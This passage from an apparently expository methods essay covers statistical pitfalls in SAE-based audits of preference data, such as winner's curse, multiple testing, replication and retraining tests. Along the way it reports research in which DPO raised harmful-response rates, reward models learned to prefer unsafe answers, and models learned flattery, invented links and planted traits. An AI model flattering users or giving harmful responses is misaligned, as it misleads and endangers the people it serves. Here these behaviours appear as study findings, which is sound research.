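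One standard correction reads the table in reverse to find the expected z-score that would produce the observed one on average, given that the feature passed. An observed 5.6 becomes 5, but an observed 5.0 becomes 3. The correction is very unstable close to the threshold, where 4.9 becomes 2 and 5.2 becomes 4. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) compares several corrections that need only a study's summary statistics. An auditor who has fresh pairs can measure the gap again instead.

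### Candidate genes

Before scanning the whole genome became affordable, most geneticists who studied common diseases tested a few variants in genes that seemed biologically relevant. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues, 2002) covers more than 600 associations reported from such work. Researchers had studied 166 of them at least three times, and only six replicated consistently. Well over half of the other 160 turned up again at least once. Chance explains part of this, because ten further tests of a null association will produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. Weak real effects and selective publication probably explain the rest.

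Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, retested the 18 candidate genes that researchers had studied for depression at least ten times. They registered their analysis plan in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on the measure of depression. The best-known candidate was a variant in a serotonin gene. A 2003 paper, cited over 8,000 times by 2018, had reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the variant's short form.

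For the 16 genes with one dominant variant, the researchers ran about 640 tests of direct effects and of interactions with trauma or poverty. At their threshold of 0.003, chance would produce about two positive results. They found one, a variant associated with symptom scores 1.7% lower per copy. As a set, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

The data were good enough to reveal real influences, such as childhood abuse, which was associated with 66% higher odds of depression. Simulations showed that the study would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for a study of 1,000 people to find, even if half the diagnoses had been made by coin toss.

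The early studies were far too small. The strongest variant in a later genome-wide study of depression multiplies the odds by only 1.044, and detecting it at p < 0.05 with 80% power takes about 34,100 people. The median study of interactions between candidate genes and the environment had 345, which gives about 6% power to detect that variant. At that power, any significant estimate would be at least seven times too large, and about one in five significant estimates would point in the wrong direction. Among studies of these interactions, 96% of published novel findings were significant, but only 27% of replication attempts were.

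These researchers tested few variants, so they needed little correction for multiple tests, but they were still at risk of false discoveries. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of Significance Thresholds for Genomewide Association Scans*, illustrate why with a single variant picked at random. With only one test, a p-value of 0.05 needs no correction. There is still little reason to believe the result, because a variant picked at random is very unlikely to affect the trait.

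An auditor who reads 65,000 labels and tests only the ten that sound like flattery can still get mostly false discoveries. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. With 80% power, a significant difference is then 95% likely to be real if one in ten such hunches is right, but only 14% likely if one in a thousand is. Testing fewer features reduces the number of false discoveries, but it doesn't make the chosen features more likely to have a real difference.

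### What each change in genetics achieved

Genome-wide studies test a large share of the common variants at once, usually at a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Dudbridge and Gusnanto trace this number to a 1996 proposal by Risch and Merikangas, who imagined testing both versions of five variants in each of 100,000 genes. That makes a million tests, and 0.05 divided by a million is 5 × 10⁻⁸. Humans have far fewer genes than that, but researchers kept the threshold because later estimates were close to it. Dudbridge and Gusnanto made one such estimate by randomly dividing about 3,000 British people into imaginary patients and controls 10,000 times and recording the smallest p-values each time. They extrapolated from the variants on their chip to the whole genome and estimated a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

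They also tried a shortcut that estimates the effective number of independent tests from the eigenvalues of the variants' correlation matrix, which gave 33,279, compared with 227,838 from the random divisions. An auditor who used this shortcut on correlated SAE features might set a threshold several times too lenient, so swapping the marks is safer.

The strict threshold dealt with chance findings, but without larger samples it would have left geneticists with almost no discoveries. Detecting the strongest depression variant at 5 × 10⁻⁸ with 80% power takes about 170,000 people, and the study that reported it had 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without. Larger samples also reduced the exaggeration of effects. Measuring the whole genome let researchers estimate each person's ancestry and adjust for it, which *Robust Findings From 25 Years of PTSD Genetics Research* describes as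 impossible with candidate-gene data alone, although the studies of height showed that this adjustment could be incomplete. Replication in separate samples caught errors peculiar to one study and provided effect estimates that selection had not inflated.

The threshold also excluded some associations that later data supported. *What should the genome-wide significance threshold be?* followed up 26 associations that had narrowly missed it, and 19 (73%) passed once the researchers added the later data.

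Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, measured how the winner's curse affected replication in 100 papers on traits such as height or cholesterol. Researchers had tried to replicate 1,652 findings in these papers. Judging by the original effect sizes, 91% should have reached p < 0.05 again, but only 48% did. Correcting the effects for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 54%. In the 39 papers that reported sample sizes accurately and used people of similar ancestry in the original and replication samples, the corrected prediction was 458 replications out of 707, and the actual number was 457.

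That near-perfect match may make the field look slightly better than it is. In *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) report that the winner's curse often isn't enough to explain failed replications, and they add confounding and differences between studies to the model.

Replication rates also depend on what counts as replication. *Bench Research Informed by GWAS Results* gives a rate of 85% for variants that passed the genome-wide threshold, in paired studies of nine traits. *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets* gives 40%, but requires an association to pass the genome-wide threshold again, which a weak true effect often fails to do. Border and colleagues retested 16 of the strongest depression variants from a genome-wide study in separate data, and only three passed,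 about as many as they expected given the median power of 14%.

### Measuring an effect where one found it

Brain-imaging researchers call the winner's curse circular analysis. In 2009, Edward Vul and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 55 papers that reported high correlations, some above 0.8, between brain activity and measures of personality or emotion. More than half had searched the brain for voxels whose correlation passed a threshold and then reported the average correlation in those same voxels. With 16 people and a threshold of p < 0.001, a voxel passes only if its correlation is at least 0.74, so the average across the selected voxels must be higher than that, whatever the true correlation is.

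Matthew Lieberman and colleagues replied that a properly corrected search of the whole brain is a valid test of whether a correlation exists, and that the reported size only describes the result. Using figures from the critique itself, they put the exaggeration at about 0.12, which they considered modest. Their defence of the test is sound, but circular selection still distorts the effect size, which matters for an auditor who ranks features by effect size, as Goodfire does by default.

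In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used three datasets totalling about 50,000 people to find out how many people such studies need. They correlated brain features, such as the connection between two regions, with traits such as cognitive ability. Among 3,928 children with clean scans, the median correlation was 0.01, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. These effects are small, and feature 3518's effect of 0.04 standard deviations is no larger.

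The researchers then drew smaller samples from the same data to imitate ordinary studies. With 25 people, about the usual sample size, a correlation could easily be off by 0.5 in either direction. They also split the children into two halves of 1,964. Even at that size, the top 1% of correlations in one half were 78% too large on average, and only 25% of the significant findings replicated at p < 0.05, compared with about 5% in samples below 500.

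Correcting for multiple tests lowered the replication rate further, because Marek and colleagues required a finding to pass the same strict threshold twice. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80% power takes 2,200 people at p < 0.05 and 9,500 with a Bonferroni correction. If an auditor splits the data as HypotheSAEs does, a finding has to pass the strict threshold only once.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) responded in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining signals from many brain regions need far fewer people than tests of single features. Marek and colleagues had also found such models more robust, so the disagreement was largely about how many people are needed. In an audit, a similar model that predicted the marks from thousands of features together would show a developer that the chosen responses differ systematically from the rejected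 ones, but not which examples to remove.

Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, criticise the practice of estimating replicability by resampling one large dataset. Resamples tend to reproduce chance patterns in the original data. If a null feature has a z-score of 3 by chance, about 85% of full-size resamples of the same pairs will give p < 0.05 again, whereas only 5% of fresh datasets would. An auditor therefore can't treat a finding as replicated just because it is stable under resampling.

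### The choices an auditor can vary

In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a study in which 70 research teams analysed the same brain scans of 108 people. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about a gambling task, and no two analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant effect, and for each of three others about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so the conclusion depended on which team did the analysis.

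A feature-based audit involves at least as many choices. The auditor chooses an SAE, a layer of the reader model, a way of pooling the tokens, a cut-off above which a feature counts as active, and a way of clustering related features. Published audits differ on several of these. Three SAEs, four layers, three pooling rules, two cut-offs and two clusterings give 144 possible audits of one dataset.

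Suppose each of the 144 versions of the audit has a family-wise error rate of 5%. The versions share their data, so they aren't independent, but if they behave like just ten independent audits, the chance of at least one false discovery is about 40%. An auditor who runs only some of the versions also raises the chance of a false discovery by trying another layer when the first list looks dull and stopping when a list looks interesting.

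Researchers in other fields deal with this by preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. Border and colleagues preregistered their plan and listed their departures from it. If an auditor chooses one of the 144 versions in advance, the error rate returns to 5%.

An auditor of preference data can make nearly all the analysis choices without the chosen and rejected marks, so committing early need not mean committing to a bad layer or a useless clustering. Before using the marks, the auditor can check how well each SAE reconstructs the activations, how accurate the labels are and whether the clusters make sense. They can also test the complete analysis on randomly swapped marks, which contain no information about the real ones, and then run it once on the real marks.

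An auditor who doesn't want to choose one version can run all 144 on every swapped copy of the data and record the largest z-score from any version. The resulting threshold accounts for searching through both versions and features. It will be higher than the threshold for one version, but not by much if the versions mostly agree.

None of this corrects an error in the plan itself. If a preregistered audit does not account for response length, differences in length will still bias its results.

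### Three kinds of replication

An auditor can retest feature 3518 on held-out rows from the same dataset, on another dataset, or with another SAE. The table shows which causes of a misleading finding each test can expose.

| Cause | Held-out rows | Another dataset | Another SAE, same rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky imbalance in the marks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Habit of one team of annotators | No | Yes | No |
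| Preference for length that most annotators share | No | No | No |
| Feature that only one SAE has | No | No | Yes |
| Label that doesn't fit | No | No | Sometimes |

Testing on held-out rows is the easiest check, and it addresses both chance findings and the winner's curse. But these rows come from the same annotators, templates and sources as the rest of the data, so effects peculiar to those will also replicate. If the auditor keeps each annotator's pairs on one side of the split, the test at least covers annotators whose pairs were not used in the search.

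Replicating a finding in another dataset is a stricter test, but a failure is difficult to interpret because the effect may differ between datasets. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and less likely to be preferred in HH-RLHF. A developer who is about to train on the Reddit data shouldn't discard a finding from it just because it fails to replicate in HH-RLHF.

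Repeating the analysis with another SAE on the same rows tests whether the finding depends on the seed, but not whether it arose by chance. If praise appeared more often in the chosen responses by luck, the same imbalance will be present when the second SAE is used.

Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, look for pairs of variables that jointly affect a prediction. They train two models on separate data, rank the pairs in the first, and keep those that the second reproduces. On French motor insurance data, the strongest pair in the first model was vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of that pattern. Vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of that pattern.

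Gao and Sun also prove that the reproduced share isn't enough by itself. Two models trained by the same algorithm can share a pattern that the algorithm creates, and the second will reproduce nearly all of it however faint it is. The method therefore also requires patterns to have a minimum strength. The same problem could arise with two SAEs, since absorption might affect the same examples of praise in both. A minimum gap would remove the faint artefacts but not the large ones.

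Requiring a finding to pass every kind of replication can reject true findings as well as false ones. With 80% power in each of three independent tests, a real difference passes all three only 51% of the time. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* (Liu, Papasian and colleagues, 2008) makes the same point about genetics, where the probability of successful replication falls with each additional study that must agree.

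### What it costs to hold data back

Splitting the data reduces power, though less than one might expect. Suppose an audit tests 65,000 features, and a real difference has an expected z-score of 6 in the full data. A Bonferroni test on all the pairs would detect that difference 86% of the time.

If the auditor splits the pairs in half, the real difference's expected z-score falls from 6 to 6/√2, or 4.2, in each half. In the first half, the auditor keeps every feature with p < 0.001. About 65 pass by chance, and adding the real differences might bring the total to 100. In the second half, the auditor tests these 100 at a threshold of 0.05/100, checking each only in the direction seen in the first half. The real difference passes each stage 83% of the time and both stages 69% of the time. About a quarter more pairs would raise the chance of passing both back to 86%.

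In return, selection does not inflate the estimate of the gap from the second half, provided that the auditor reports that estimate whether or not the feature passes. Geneticists often pool the two stages for their final estimate to regain precision. Palmer and Pe'er regret this, because including the discovery sample reintroduces some of the exaggeration.

Splitting the data reduces statistical power more for rare features. If a feature separates only 20 pairs, each half contains about ten. Even if all ten favour the chosen response, the p-value is 0.002, which is too large to pass the first stage. An auditor looking for something that rare would do better to collect more examples of it.

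### Glyph's 4,463 associations

In the audit most like a genome-wide study, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (*Glyph*, 2026) trained SAEs on embeddings of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests. They then looked for features that predict which diseases a patient will develop one to four years later. The discovery data came from 14,652 patients at a Stanford hospital. With 4,285 features and 141 diseases, there were 604,185 combinations, so the Bonferroni threshold was 8.28 × 10⁻⁸, close to the one used in genetics. The associations with higher risk that met this threshold numbered 4,463 and involved 397 features.

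The researchers froze the SAEs and retested these associations on patients who had played no part in the search, using BH at 5%.

| Held-out group | Patients | Associations retested | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 3,095 (69%) |
| Community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 3,314 (74%) |
| Mayo Clinic | 6,085 | 3,109 | 1,701 (55%) |

The Mayo Clinic retest left out laboratory features because too few patients there had results. The first two rates are close to the 75% that *LabWAS* reports for 1,313 known genetic variants retested in hospital records, where power was the main limit. Power probably matters here too, because the first held-out group had about a third as many scans as the main discovery set. An association that had only just passed, with a z-score of 5.4, would have an expected z-score of at most about 3.1 in that group. It would fail about one time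 in six even without any exaggeration from the winner's curse.

Some of the changes between hospitals have causes other than selection. Each standard deviation increase in a feature for cirrhosis of the liver was associated with 2.45 times the odds of later liver cancer in the discovery data and 1.64 times at the Mayo Clinic. The original z-score was about 13, so far above the threshold that selection can hardly have inflated the estimate. The patients, or the way doctors record diagnoses, must differ between hospitals. Of the 32 associations for a metastatic cancer feature, 25 replicated at the same hospital, 26 at the community hospital and none at the Mayo Clinic, which the researchers attribute to coding practices.

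Adjusting for confounders removed far more associations than replication did. Holland and colleagues adjusted each association in the discovery data for six basic variables, such as age and smoking, and for up to ten other features. Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (27%) remained. Fluid in the abdomen predicted 68 diseases before the adjustment and 14 after, presumably because many kinds of serious illness cause fluid to build up. That confounding exists in every hospital, so retesting the unadjusted association elsewhere can't reveal it.

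The 27% is a rough figure. The researchers did not adjust for any confounder whose correlation with the tested feature was 0.35 or more, because doing so might have removed real effects. They chose this cut-off by inspecting examples, and report that the results were sensitive to it. They also treated repeat scans of the same patient as independent, but with about 1.4 scans per patient, this probably accounts for very few of the 4,463.

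Glyph is nevertheless a much stronger design than a ranked list from one dataset, and its retests show that these 397 features predict disease elsewhere. Its main gap is that the retests don't show whether a second set of SAEs would have found the same concepts. The researchers compared five levels of sparsity and three SAE designs, chose one combination, and used the same trained SAEs at every hospital.

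### Features are not genotypes

Genetics has succeeded partly because a person's inherited variants are fixed at conception and laboratories can measure common ones very accurately. Laboratories that study the same variant are also measuring the same thing, so they can pool their samples. Feature 3518, however, is defined only within its own SAE. Another laboratory can use that SAE, as Glyph's held-out sites did, but if it trains a new one, it has to decide which of the new features, if any, corresponds to feature 3518.

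Poor matching makes true findings look weaker. Suppose the counterpart's activity has a correlation of 0.7 with that of feature 3518, and is related to the marks only through what the two features share. The counterpart's expected z-score on the same pairs is then 2.9, compared with 4.2 for feature 3518. In this respect, matched features are more like brain scans than genotypes. In the three datasets that Marek and colleagues used, the reliability of the connectivity measurements was between 0.39 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

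Auditors have to work out a significance threshold for each dictionary and dataset, because an SAE's designer chooses how many features it has. Geneticists could reuse one threshold, 5 × 10⁻⁸, in every study of a similar population, because the genome contains a limited amount of common variation and they only had to estimate the number of independent tests once.

Auditors can test a feature's effect by changing it directly, which geneticists cannot ethically do with people's genomes. For example, an auditor can take a few thousand responses, add "Great question!" to a random half, and ask new annotators to choose between responses with and without the phrase. This would separate the annotators' preference for praise from their preference for whatever usually accompanies it, which another retest of the original comparison would not do.

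## From a difference in the data to a change in the model

Even if annotators do prefer responses that open with "Great question!", a model trained on their choices may use the phrase no more often than before.

### Why a real difference may not carry over

Concepts that occur together share the credit for a response being chosen. In a much simplified model, a response's score is w₁a + w₂b, where a is how strongly the model represents praise and b is how strongly it represents warmth. If every chosen response has both and every rejected response has neither, each training step changes w₁ in proportion to a and w₂ in proportion to b. If both weights start at zero, praise and warmth contribute to the final score in the ratio a² to b². If the model represents warmth twice as strongly as praise, warmth gets 80% of the credit. The model will then become warmer in many ways but praise only modestly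 more.

Bhalla and colleagues found this kind of entanglement in formatting. In separate attempts, they tried to stop DPO on Dolci from teaching a model to use bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules or em dashes, all of which a text search can count. Targeting one habit generally reduced the others too, partly because some detectors for a single habit responded to fancy formatting in general. Detectors built from SAE features were more specific, but using them removed less of the targeted habit.

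Rare patterns also provide little training signal. A group that makes up 0.1% of Dolci has about 260 pairs. With batches of 128 pairs, one pass through the data takes about 2,030 updates, and only about one in eight of them includes a pair from the group, alongside 127 others. The model can still learn something from such a group if the group's prompts are unusual and nothing else in the data has the opposite effect, but a developer shouldn't count on it.

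The model's starting point matters too. In theory, the best response to a reward r, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

If praise earns a fixed extra reward and nothing else changes, training multiplies the odds of praise by a fixed factor. With a factor of two, a model that praises 50% of questions will praise 67% of them. A model that already praises 97% will rise to 98.5%, and one that praises 0.01% will rise to 0.02%, so the same preference in the data produces a visible change only in the first model.

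The model Bhalla and colleagues trained already scored high on 15 sycophancy tests before DPO, which may be why DPO hardly changed its overall sycophancy. To teach a model traits it didn't have, they also had to alter the earlier training stage, in which the model imitates example responses. More aggressive DPO settings could have taught the traits without that change, but would have weakened the model's general abilities.

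### Predicted and observed change on Dolci

To test how well their audit predicts training, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Dolci. They sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO, ran both sets through an SAE, and measured how much each group of features had changed. They then compared these changes with the chosen-minus-rejected differences in the data.

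For the dataset-wide view, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). For the view that starts from particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. The researchers expected this second figure to be lower because many of those prompt groups are small.

An R² of 0.9 is good evidence that DPO moves the model in roughly the direction of the data. It's much weaker evidence about any single row of the audit, because R² can depend mostly on a few large changes. Suppose 40 of 814 feature groups change a lot and the audit predicts those changes perfectly. In the other 774, the predicted and observed changes are both about a twentieth as large and are unrelated to each other. R² would still be about 0.9, although the predictions are worthless for 95% of the groups.

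The large changes are also likely to be the least surprising. If chosen responses are longer and more heavily formatted, and DPO shifts the model's responses in the same direction, hundreds of features will rise together as predicted. A useful baseline would be the R² of a prediction from length and formatting alone.

Another problem is that the prediction and the measured outcome are both based on SAE features. The invented feature labelled "apologies to the user", for example, is also active when a character in a story apologises. If the chosen responses contain more fiction, DPO may teach the model to write more fiction. The feature would then become more active, as predicted, even though the model apologises to users no more than before. The comparison can therefore confirm that a feature's activity changes, but not that its label is correct, and it can't detect changes in behaviour that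 the SAE doesn't represent. The prompts also came from Dolci, so the agreement between prediction and outcome may be weaker on prompts unlike the training data.

### Safety, where the outcome was independent

The audit's finding about unsafe requests has better support, because Bhalla and colleagues checked it with public safety benchmarks instead of the SAE. They also retrained four models without the 5% of preference pairs in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. They identified these pairs with a refusal detector built from each model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful response.

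| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO without the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% |

For the two smaller models, the researchers tried removing 1%, 3% and 5% and reported the best result, which slightly exaggerates the benefit. But they tried only one setting on the two larger models, and the improvement was at least as large. The 70B model was trained on a different preference dataset, so the problem isn't limited to Dolci.

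The table doesn't include a run that removed a *random* 5% of the pairs. It seems unlikely that a random cut would reduce harmful responses this much in all four models, but such a run would show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right pairs. Filtering also slightly reduced the 8B model's compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests, from 98.8% after ordinary DPO to 96.0% after the filtered version.

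This is the paper's strongest evidence for the training-effect claim. But it concerns a broad behaviour with thousands of relevant pairs, and a specially built detector, rather than a row of SAE features, chose the pairs.

### Four odd behaviours

The results were weaker for the narrower findings. Bhalla and colleagues wrote 100 test prompts for each of the four odd behaviours that people had identified in the prompt-based view. All four behaviours increased after DPO. The last column shows the best result from the researchers' attempts to prevent the increase.

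| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Flatulence fan fiction (1–7 scale) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Invented links (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for odd physics questions (1–7 scale) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

Four out of four is encouraging, but it isn't a success rate for the audit, because less striking findings might do worse.

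The increases also don't show which examples were responsible. Goodfire writes that its approach "hands you the specific clusters of examples responsible", and the direct test of that claim is to remove those examples. The researchers tried this with two sets of flagged examples, and neither removal helped. The model named the benchmark 28% of the time when it trained without the flagged prompts about benchmarks, compared with 25% when it trained on everything. Without the flagged fan fiction, the score was 3.91 instead of 3.87.

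Removing all 9,732 pairs whose chosen response contained a link, or 3.75% of the data, undid only about 15% of the increase in links. Links were still the only one of the four behaviours for which the improvement was statistically reliable, and that result was the best of five attempts.

For physics flattery, the intervention was *reward shaping*, which keeps all the pairs but adjusts the DPO loss for each one according to how much more flattery the chosen response contains than the rejected one. This reduces how strongly training rewards flattery. The strongest version undid nearly half of the increase in flattery, but this could have been due to chance.

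Small tests are part of the problem. If removing the benchmark prompts had halved the increase, bringing the figure down from 25% to 16.5%, a comparison with 100 prompts per model would have detected the change only about a third of the time. But an effect that large should still tend to lower the measured figure.

Bhalla and colleagues suspect that related data elsewhere taught the same behaviours. This is plausible, because they found a much larger group of similar fan fiction in the data for the earlier training stage, which filtering the preference pairs doesn't remove. But the flagged examples may also have contributed very little, and a removal test alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

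### Planted traits and planted nulls

Another way to test an audit is to add something to the data and see what happens. Bhalla and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B five traits, one at a time: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and mentioning goblins whatever the topic. For each trait, a language model rewrote 87,000 responses in the earlier training stage and wrote 13,680 new preference pairs, about 5% of the data in each stage. In each new pair, the chosen response had the trait and the rejected one was neutral.

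DPO produced the intended traits, and the goblin model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to ordinary benchmark questions. The researchers then repeated DPO with four kinds of countermeasure, which in most cases reduced the traits substantially. Deleting individual words from training worked less well for diffuse traits such as formality than for goblins, where the word to delete is easy to find.

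These experiments show that data can instil a trait and that a developer who knows what to look for can suppress it. Goodfire goes further and writes that its pipeline identified the goblins, but in the paper's experiment the researchers built their goblin detector from separate examples they had written to contain goblins. Because the countermeasures relied on knowing the trait in advance, the experiment doesn't test whether a search through 65,000 features would have found it. Each trait was also about 50 times as common as a typical 0.1% prompt group.

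A blind version would be more informative. One team could plant 20 traits at frequencies from 0.05% to 5%, and another could run the audit without knowing what they were. If the second team found 16 of them, the power would be about 80%, and the frequencies of the four it missed would show how rare a trait has to be to go undetected.

Even a blind version would provide no information about false findings, because every planted trait is real. An audit that reported all 65,000 features would recover all 20. The first team should therefore plant *known nulls* as well, and can design them for each of the three claims:

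- For the difference claim, write goblins into 2,000 pairs, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether they go in the chosen or the rejected response. The audit shouldn't report a preference for goblins.
- For the label claim, add apologies by fictional characters to the chosen responses only, and apologies to the user equally to both sides. A report that the data reward apologising to users would be false.
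- For the training-effect claim, train on the data with the randomly placed goblins. If the model mentions goblins noticeably more often afterwards, something other than the preference is responsible.

If none of 100 planted nulls appears on the auditor's list, the false positive rate for nulls of that kind is probably below 3%. That isn't nearly precise enough to check a Bonferroni threshold for 65,000 tests, and randomly swapping the marks can check it with far less work. Planted nulls are useful because they pass through the whole audit, including the labelling model and the person who decides which rows look interesting.

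### Flipping a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues changed the preference labels instead of the texts. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, in which voters had often preferred a toxic answer. They then trained a reward model on the modified dataset, using Llama-3.2-3B, and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

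Trained on the original votes, the reward model got 8.9% of the safety questions right. Random guessing would get 25%, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy rose as the researchers flipped more pairs, and reached 46.2% after 1,000. Changes in the results on maths, following instructions and other subjects were within the margin of error.

The experiment needs a comparison with 1,000 random flips because random flips add noise to the marks, and noise pushes a model towards the 25% it would score by guessing. For a model at 8.9%, that would be an improvement, so some of the gain could in principle come from noise. Noise can't explain a score well above 25%, however, so the refusal pairs must account for at least the last 21 points.

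A second comparison could flip 1,000 pairs found by a text search for phrases such as "I can't help with that". If this worked equally well, the developer wouldn't need an SAE to fix the problem, although the audit would still have been useful for finding it.

Flipping is also a stronger intervention than removal. A flipped pair trains the model to prefer the refusal, so the result shows that these 1,000 pairs can change the reward model's behaviour, but not that they caused the original 8.9% accuracy. To test that, the researchers would have to retrain the model without the pairs and see whether accuracy rose. A reward model only scores responses, so a developer who wants to know how a chatbot will behave has to train the chatbot too.

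### Editing a feature is different from observing it

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the way a feature varies with a model's output across ordinary texts doesn't, in general, determine what will happen if someone changes the feature.

Suppose, for example, that two features always have the same value in ordinary texts, and the output is set equal to the second. Changing the first feature alone then has no effect on the output. But a straight-line fit of the output to the first feature has a slope of 1, which suggests that raising the feature by one unit would raise the output by one unit. More ordinary texts can't correct this error, because the two features are equal in all of them. The proof extends this to any direction in which the observed activations don't vary. Two models can agree on every observed text and still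 respond to a change in that direction by completely different amounts.

The researchers measured the problem on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. For features selected by a standard importance test, the typical effect of a small edit was only 2.8–4.6% of what a straight-line fit implied.

Guo and colleagues also removed features one at a time. The fit predicted the direction of the effect correctly in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for a prediction from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the activations. The fit scored below 50% partly because it used only the last token. If a feature was never active there, the fit predicted no effect, which they counted as wrong.

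In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, but it illustrates that a top-ranked feature can affect the model's output less than one ranked much lower.

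These experiments edit activations while the model's weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights, so neither the proof nor the percentages apply directly to DPO. Association may well predict the effects of training better than the effects of editing, because DPO itself learns from the association between responses and marks. That would fit the R² of 0.9. But features that always occur together cause the same difficulty in training, as the example of praise and warmth showed.

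Gradients could also provide a cheap check on the training-effect claim. If L is the DPO loss on a flagged pair and B is a score for the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a flattering reply, one small plain gradient step of size η on that pair changes B by about

−η × (∇B · ∇L)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. An auditor can average this over the flagged pairs and compare it with the average for random pairs. The approximation only holds for a small step, and DPO on Dolci takes about 2,000 of them, so this can help decide which findings deserve a training run but can't replace one.

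### How to design a retraining test

A sound test of whether flagged pairs cause a behaviour compares at least three versions of the training run:

1. DPO on all the pairs.
2. DPO without the flagged pairs.
3. DPO without the same number of random pairs, matched to the flagged ones on length, source and topic.

The important comparison is between the second and third versions. They train on the same number of pairs, so a difference between them can't come from one having less data. Matching on topic matters most for narrow findings. To test whether flattering answers to physics questions cause flattery, for example, the third version should drop physics pairs in which the chosen response is no more flattering than the rejected one. Otherwise the model might flatter less only because it has seen fewer odd physics questions.

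Each version of the training data needs several training runs with different random seeds, because the seed changes the order of the data and therefore the final model. The training run is the unit of analysis. Testing one model on thousands of prompts gives a precise estimate for that model, but doesn't measure how much results vary between runs.

Suppose a behaviour appears in 25% of replies on average, its rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, and the auditor tests each model on 400 prompts. With one run per version, the standard error of the difference is about 5.2 points, and adding more prompts could not reduce it below 4.2. With five runs per version, the standard error falls to 2.3 points, which gives the test about a 90% chance of detecting a drop of 8.5 points.

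The auditor can compute the p-value by shuffling the runs between the two versions. With three runs each, there are only 20 ways to divide them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. The minimum falls to 0.03 with four runs each and 0.008 with five.

The measure of the behaviour should be independent of the audit and fixed before training starts. A text search is ideal for behaviours it can detect, such as including links or mentioning goblins. For other behaviours, people or a language model can judge the replies without knowing which version of the model produced them. The test prompts should be new, and some should lie outside the flagged topic to show whether the behaviour has spread beyond it. An auditor who measures many behaviours also has to correct for the number of behaviours tested.

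If the behaviour is just as common without the flagged pairs, the auditor can train the starting model on those pairs alone to help explain why. If the behaviour increases, the flagged pairs can cause it, and other data must have caused it when they were missing. If it doesn't increase, the audit probably flagged the wrong examples. For the fan fiction, this would help to distinguish the two explanations that the removal test left open.

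Ten or more training runs for every finding would soon take too much compute, but several findings can share the same runs. An auditor could take five flagged groups and three random groups of similar size, and plan 16 runs that each leave out half of the eight groups in a balanced pattern. Each group is then missing from eight runs and present in the other eight, so all 16 runs contribute to the estimate for every group. Testing the groups one at a time with the same precision would take 72 runs. The random groups serve as known nulls, so a flagged group fails the test if removing it affects the model no more than removing a random group does.

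This design works best when the groups have separate effects. If two groups teach the same behaviour, removing only one may change little, so the auditor has to look at the runs that lack both.

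## What standard of evidence to require before acting on a concept

How much evidence developers need before acting on a concept depends on what they plan to do and the consequences of being wrong. They don't need 16 training runs to justify spending ten minutes reading some flagged examples. Deleting thousands of preference pairs, or announcing that somebody else's dataset teaches models to do harm, requires stronger evidence.

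### When to act on an uncertain finding

Let p be the probability that a finding is false. Acting on a false finding costs c_act, and ignoring a true one costs c_miss. On average, acting costs p × c_act and ignoring costs (1 − p) × c_miss, so acting is cheaper when

p < c_miss / (c_miss + c_act)

If ignoring a true finding does nine times as much harm as acting on a false one, the developer should act whenever p, the probability that the finding is false, is below 90%. This includes many findings that are probably false. If the harms are reversed, the cutoff is 10%.

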